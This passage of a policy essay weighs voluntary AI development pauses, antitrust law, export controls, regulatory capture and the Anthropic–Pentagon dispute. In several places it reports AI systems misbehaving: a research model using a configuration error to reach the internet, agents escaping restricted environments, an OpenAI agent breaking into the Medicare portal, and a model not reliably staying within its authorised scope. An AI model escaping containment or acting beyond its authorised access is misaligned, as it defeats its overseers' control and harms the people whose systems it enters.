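|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Race | 75% |
| One developer, almost to a halt | Cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing | 57% |
| All three, almost to a halt | – | 6% |

One developer's restraint therefore achieves about 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every developer. The White House Accord wouldn't slow this race, because it calls for audits but doesn't limit speed. The audits could still make the race safer. But when Gan raises every developer's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the developers also put more into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

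The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, a common limit reduces it to about 4 per cent. One company pausing alone does some good, but much less than a common rule, and this comparison is more useful than any single figure.

### What the companies had promised

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

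In the 2013 model, too, a leader can be safe without losing the race only if it is well ahead. Anthropic could reasonably say that a pause by a company without a lead achieves little, and Gan's figures partly support that. But a promise to pause only when far ahead gives the public no protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) similarly lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

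These conditions make the clause less alarming than it sounds, because they would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other if both followed them. But OpenAI could still lower its standards towards those of the least careful developer, and OpenAI itself would judge the risk.

OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified the model Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

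### The pauses of 2026

The companies' conduct that year was better than these documents might suggest. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety after the break-in at Hugging Face. The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for models OpenAI was preparing for release.

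The September pause was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now bars internet access during this training.

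| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | The discovery of its own break-ins |
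| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days in September | A model reaching the internet |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | From November to January | No security incident, according to Amodei |

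These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work without a government order. But OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to its computing needs, an expense that a careless rival could avoid.

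The first four pauses are weaker evidence of restraint because they were short and followed a failure. A company whose agents have just escaped needs to repair its systems anyway, partly to protect itself. None of these pauses shows that a company would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident. Despite the August pause, OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

A short pause may also do little about the larger danger. In Gan's main example, one more month of safety research reduces the remaining hazard by about 8 per cent, so 11 days would reduce it by about 3 per cent, and only for the company that paused. This estimate leaves out the weaknesses OpenAI fixed in its systems, which was probably the most valuable result. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production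 safeguards, but the two groups hadn't checked the fixes.

The decisions in the last two rows are better evidence for self-regulation. OpenAI held back a finished product because of its own tests, and Anthropic delayed training a new model by two months, though no new incident had occurred. But both decisions came after a summer of bad publicity, while investigators and legislators were watching closely. A defender of self-regulation can reply that concern for reputation is supposed to lead companies to make such decisions.

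Neither company has yet had to maintain a long pause while its main rival released a much stronger model, which would be the hardest test. Both were repairing their systems during the same summer, so neither could use the whole of the other's pause to pull ahead. Anthropic's delay could become such a test, depending on what its competitors do before January.

### Calls for a common pace

Industry leaders have begun to ask for limits that would bind their rivals too. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. It proposed embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the step a company can most easily take alone.

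Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In September, OpenAI asked for international standards, partly to solve what it called collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

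These requests are some evidence that the companies don't expect voluntary restraint to last, but they could also be self-serving. Adam Smith warned in *The Wealth of Nations* that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation tends to end in a conspiracy against the public. He added that the law can't prevent such meetings but should do nothing to encourage them or make them necessary.

The libertarian objection is that an agreement to slow down is a cartel. An ordinary cartel limits what its members produce so that they can charge more. Developers that slowed down together could similarly spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer, while customers waited for better ones. If the state enforced the limit, a newcomer couldn't break the cartel by moving faster. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established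 companies and their profits.

Gan's model shows why this suspicion is hard to dismiss. The common limit that makes the race so much safer is defined as the one that maximises the developers' joint payoff, and the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting. Developers could therefore make the same agreement for safety or to benefit themselves as a cartel, and observers can't tell which from the agreement's existence alone.

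But the objection is also a problem for people who trust voluntary restraint. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels break down when members can secretly undercut each other. A voluntary pause can break down for the same reason, since a developer gains by training in secret while the others wait. Someone who expects cheating to destroy price-fixing agreements should expect it to threaten safety agreements too. The libertarian's main fear must then be a slowdown that the state enforces, because enforcement might make it last.

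The terms of an agreement can make the cartel explanation more or less plausible. A pause is easier to defend if it applies equally to newcomers and ends when a developer meets a published safety condition, rather than when the members decide. An agreement that also covered prices or divided customers would be very hard to defend. Gan supports a similar distinction between standards for safety or the pace of research and agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting such standards from competition law would be harmless.

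### What antitrust law allows

A single developer may pause whenever it likes, but competitors who agree to pause together risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn price-fixing and similar agreements without considering whether they had benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition.

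An agreement about the speed of research can break antitrust law. In 1969 the American government accused the main car manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. The case is also a warning, since the alleged conspiracy slowed technology that would have protected the public.

A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that the rule of reason doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

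Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged by the rule of reason under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Developers could probably write a common test for dangerous capabilities this way. The Act is less likely to cover a promise to stop research, because it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside their joint venture. Gan also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

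The President's approval of those meetings might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies for propping up prices, even though they argued that federal officials had encouraged the scheme. A statute could protect AI developers, and American courts generally exempt joint lobbying from antitrust law. Developers would therefore take less legal risk by asking Congress for a common pause than by arranging one themselves.

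Many libertarians would rather repeal antitrust law than add an exemption to it. Hayek preferred to make agreements in restraint of trade legally unenforceable. Under his approach, developers could agree to pause without committing an offence, but cheating would remain a problem because none of them could sue a member that broke the agreement.

### Rivals abroad

An American law can't make a laboratory in another country pause. Opponents of slowing down therefore argue that a common rule for American companies would give the lead to a foreign rival, most likely a Chinese one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about the race to build AI with general human abilities, describes the strong form of this view, which holds that a government should avoid imposing rules that slow its own developers and should try to slow everyone else's.

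The objection is strongest when the race is close. If American developers are well ahead, they can use part of their lead to work on safety and still finish first. Gan's results also suggest that slowing some racers reduces the risk even if the others continue. But a foreign government might respond to an American pause by speeding up, and it might have fewer commercial reasons than a company to fear a disaster.

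*Against racing to AGI* answers the objection on its own terms, arguing that racing may not serve a country's self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. The reasoning is that winning is worth little if the winner loses control of the AI. This reply is convincing only if governments believe the danger is large and would reach them too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk leads to racing, and they think the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

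National law can still reach some foreign developers. A country can require every company that sells frontier models there to meet the same conditions, wherever it trains them. If the United States did this, a foreign company that wanted American customers would have a reason to comply. The rule wouldn't reach a government that trained a model for its own use, or a developer that published its model's weights online.

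An international agreement could cover the government, but secrecy would make it fragile, as it does agreements between companies. Each country would need some way to tell whether the other was still training models, preferably without seeing its military or commercial secrets. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the United States to support an effort to develop such tools. That work could start before any country agreed to slow down.

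## Whether the state would do better

A law would not necessarily work better than self-regulation, even though competition can weaken a voluntary pause and developers can hide what outsiders need to know. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", in which people compare a real market with an ideal government and conclude that the government should take over. A fairer comparison would be between the AI companies and the officials who would actually supervise them. These officials have their own career interests, limited budgets and incomplete knowledge.

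### How an industry acquires its regulator

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually want regulation and get the kind they want. The state can do things for companies that they can't easily do for themselves, such as keeping out newcomers, holding back substitutes and fixing prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly between American states and hadn't let any new company start a major airline since the Board was created in 1938.

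The public rarely stops this because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to what 100 million people pay for AI services, and three companies share the $200 million. No customer will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2, but each company could spend $10 million a year lobbying for it and still make a large profit.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Ball points out that in technical fields capture can grow out of ordinary contact, because officials have to ask the companies how the technology works. An official who wants to know whether a containment test is any good will probably phone an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic.

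The airline example also counts against Stigler, because Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978 although most of the big airlines opposed it. An industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to prevent this. However, travellers had to wait 40 years for deregulation.

### What officials and majorities want

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assume that people are no more selfless in government than in the market. An official may sincerely want to protect the public and also want a promotion, a larger budget and no scandals. She will be publicly blamed if she approves an AI model that later helps someone black out a city, but if she delays a harmless model that would have helped chemists find a drug, the patients will never know what they missed. She therefore has good reason to be too cautious, unless her superiors mainly want to beat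 China, when she may not be cautious enough.

Buchanan and Tullock also answer the argument from externalities. They accept that private decisions can harm outsiders, but argue that a vote can too, because the losing side has to live with the result. Tullock illustrated this with 100 farmers who vote on repairs to their local roads. In a version with invented figures, repairing one farmer's road costs $1,000 and is worth $600 to him, so he wouldn't pay for it himself. But 51 farmers can vote to repair only their own roads and divide the bill among all 100. Each farmer then pays $510, which leaves the 51 with a gain of $90 each and the other 49 with nothing for their money. Together, the farmers spend $51,000 on repairs worth $30,600.

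An AI bill could pass in the same way. If one legislator wants a clause that protects lawyers from competition and another wants one for radiologists, they might vote for each other's clauses and leave everybody who uses AI worse off.

This is a serious objection to regulation in general, but Buchanan and Tullock wanted people to compare the drawbacks of leaving a decision private with those of making it collectively, not to conclude that the state should do nothing. A clumsy law could be worth having if it made a trillion-dollar cyberattack noticeably less likely, but it would be hard to defend if it only stopped chatbots from being rude.

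### Whether safety rules build a moat

AI Central, a newsletter critical of the largest developers, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly described their safety campaign as a moat, meant to shut out competitors through the cost of compliance. The newsletter makes a similar argument about the White House Accord. The companies that signed it already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the Accord into law, they would already comply with rules they had written, while smaller rivals would have to build these systems from scratch.

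There is little direct evidence on what frontier safety laws cost small developers, but research on other European rules gives Ferguson some support. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk uses of AI, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A start-up might have to employ one or two fewer engineers to cover these costs, which would be negligible for OpenAI.

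Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, has a longer record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store left the market after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that the market for technology that websites get from other companies became 17 per cent more concentrated within a week. Some of the lost apps may have deserved to go, but the law also seems to have unintentionally helped Google.

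The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, while California's heaviest frontier duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. If those duties cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would take 1 per cent of revenue from a company at the threshold and 0.025 per cent from a company with $20 billion. This would put the smaller company at a disadvantage, but training a frontier model costs it far more than complying. Waiting months for a licence could do much more damage, since a newcomer may run out of money before it has anything to sell. Ferguson's complaint is therefore stronger against licensing than against a duty to report.

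Ball fears lobbying by the professions that AI threatens, and doubts that AI companies are the main danger. He wrote in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, while some of the most powerful groups in American politics, such as schools, hospitals and banks, had reason to resist AI. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, which gives him an interest in this argument that he didn't have when he made it.

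Both kinds of capture depend on how much power there is to capture. A general AI regulator could help a doctors' association by restricting medical chatbots, but a law that only requires developers to report break-ins offers the association almost nothing. Not every federal proposal seems to favour the industry, either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported in June that industry groups, civil society and labour had all opposed the draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. But companies in the industry have different interests, so a large developer can support a bill that its smaller competitors oppose.

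### Standards that go out of date

*Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses a phrase from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, "Ready! Fire! Aim!", to describe rules made before anyone understands the problem. It argues that regulators should first demonstrate a problem, then define the outcome they want and compare several solutions. The containment failures of 2026 would meet the first requirement. But regulators might not be able to demonstrate the danger of a model that could help someone design an epidemic until people had died, so requiring evidence first works better for some dangers than for others.

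Even when everyone agrees on the problem, the test used to measure it can quickly become too easy. In 2018 researchers released GLUE, a set of nine tests of how well programs understand English. Programs passed its estimate of human performance in little more than a year. The researchers released a harder version in 2019, and programs passed the human estimate on that one in less than two years. If a legislature had written GLUE into law as the test for an advanced system, officials would soon have been unable to tell a strong system from a very strong one with it.

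The compute thresholds in frontier laws have aged in a similar way. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods add to the problem, and Ball put their improvement at about 400 per cent a year. If that means a fivefold gain, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year will take 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Cheaper computing also brings ordinary models over the threshold, so the law can burden harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

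A duty to publish safety tests partly avoids the problem of outdated rules. It doesn't name a test, so engineers can drop a useless one without waiting for the legislature to vote. But the law still has to define who must publish, and a spending threshold will probably remain a useful way to do that for longer than a compute threshold.

A duty to report incidents also needs a definition of an incident, which can go out of date quickly. California's definition had been in force for less than six months when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, and it probably didn't cover that break-in. A definition based on something familiar, such as entering a computer without its owner's permission, should last longer than a list of the catastrophes that legislators could foresee in 2025.

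### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Officials can also misuse a power that is up to date. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of a conflict that began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

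On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth could choose whichever statute gave him more leverage, although it is hard to see how one company could be both a threat to the country and essential to it.

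Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

| | California, August | Washington, D.C., September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
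| Does the government have to show a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the government had acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Effect of skipping the required procedure | It helped to make the designation unlawful | None, because the error was harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, by two votes to one |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from anyone it liked. But its whole justification for the three actions at issue was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of them. The government had also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic, the alleged saboteur. In May, while defending the designation in court, it was working out how to adopt Anthropic's newest model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*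 (2026).

The government had a better case than this suggests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court in Washington thought it reasonable to worry that lives could be lost if a model stopped cooperating during an operation. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) argues that a supplier of critical technology creates this uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

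That is a good reason to buy from someone else. In January Hegseth had told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, a general condition that any supplier can accept or decline. The ban on contractors' unrelated business went much further, because it punished one company for declining the clause and keeping two safeguards against misuse.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the September ruling stands, other developers will have to consider it when they decide which uses to forbid. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn a law traditionally aimed at hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against American companies whose restrictions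 hinder the government.

### Three weeks of export control

A different department, using a different power, issued the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Researchers at Amazon wrote the report that prompted it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but it also makes AI models. If one company's report can take another's product offline within days, a less scrupulous company could use one to hurt a rival.

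Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every customer because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. An official who had asked beforehand how customers log in might have foreseen this. The government later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and then lifted the controls entirely.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had by then promised to let federal officials test new models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Pre-release testing may well be a good idea, but no law had required it, and a rival couldn't tell whether it would have to make the same promises. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been difficult with its best model offline. A company in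 that position has little freedom to refuse, even if it calls its promises voluntary.

A defender of the order could reply that officials had to act before they knew everything, because criminals might have used the flaw to attack a power grid while officials waited for Congress. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary emergency power, but it doesn't justify basing that power on export law or making the company guess what would satisfy the government.

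The Cato Institute sees the same fault in the White House Accord. The Accord is fairly clear about what companies should do, but it doesn't say which agency decides whether their internal controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. It also doesn't say whether the penalty would be a fine or something closer to a ban, as in June. Cato concludes that the executive has wide latitude to punish developers with little justification, and that the Pentagon dispute showed this latitude to be "ripe for abuse" and contrary to the rule of law. Hayek's demand that people know the rules beforehand applies to the penalties as well as the duties.

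### A state that wakes late

In his later book *The Limits of Liberty: Between Anarchy and Leviathan* (1975), Buchanan thought people needed a state to protect their rights, but that the state would outgrow that job unless a constitution held it back. People should agree on the limits before anybody knows who will benefit from breaking them. His argument begins with people who accept government and law because they lose too much without them. It seems to follow that the more frightened they are, the worse the terms they will accept.

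Ball similarly fears a state monopoly on AI, and in Hyperdimensional he cites the Pentagon dispute as a sign that security officials will try to take control. If it is only during a disaster that they grasp what AI can do, nobody will have much patience for drafting limits on their power.

The Patriot Act is an uncomfortable precedent. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section of the act to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans who weren't suspected of anything. The public learned of this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

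This gives a libertarian a reason to prefer a clear statute now over an informal accord. A statute can name the responsible agency, cap the penalty, and let a court review the agency's decisions. It can also make the power lapse unless Congress renews it. An accord does none of this, and the government keeps all its other powers while the accord is in force.

But a statute is no guarantee. The Pentagon beat Anthropic in court in Washington under an act of Congress, largely because the act covered "any person" and not only an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the court excused the Pentagon for skipping a mandatory procedure. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so the hearings and deadlines in an AI safety law might restrain the government less in a crisis than the law's sponsors expect. A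 libertarian could also reply to Ball that an agency set up early has more time to expand. Both risks are real, and officials could still use export controls or procurement law unless the statute ruled that out.

### What public enforcement has done so far

The record of enforcement is short. The most visible step so far came in August 2026, when the European Commission began sending developers binding questions. The Commission could not fine anyone before that month, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both happened earlier. No fine under the AI Act or California's SB 53 has been widely reported. This could be because companies are complying, because investigations take time, or because regulators aren't looking very hard, and a few months is too short to tell which.

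Governments have achieved more in testing, where they have had almost no power to compel anyone. In 2023 Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test frontier models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

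Government experts knew less than OpenAI about how its products worked, but they found things the company had missed. This counts against the view that the knowledge problem makes such experts useless. They only had to attack the company's agent and report what happened, not decide how to build it. However, a developer can refuse them access unless it has published its model's weights.

Politics affects these institutes too. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed the American AI Safety Institute and gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An election can change which dangers the same experts test for.

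### Which failures belong to which powers

Some of these problems come with any law, and others mainly with licences and orders to particular companies.

| Problem | Duty to publish or report | Detailed technical standard | Licence or case-by-case order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest groups influence the wording | Yes | Yes | Yes, and they can lobby over each decision |
| Officials enforce it selectively | Yes | Yes | Yes |
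| The rule goes out of date | Partly | Quickly | Less, since officials can adapt |
| Officials need to know how to make a model safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Officials can keep out a newcomer | Hardly | Through costly requirements | Directly, or by delay |
| Officials can demand unrelated concessions | With difficulty | With difficulty | Easily |

The third row supports case-by-case control. An official who can judge each model separately could have dealt with o1-mini the day it appeared, whatever its training compute. But she could also use that freedom to hold back a company that has annoyed her superiors, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether she is judging the model or punishing the company.

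Selective enforcement is the hardest problem to remove, because someone must decide whom to prosecute even under a simple reporting law. An Attorney General could pursue a late report from a company that criticises the governor and overlook one from a donor. The company could at least protect itself by reporting on time, whereas Anthropic could have done so in February only by giving up the two restrictions.
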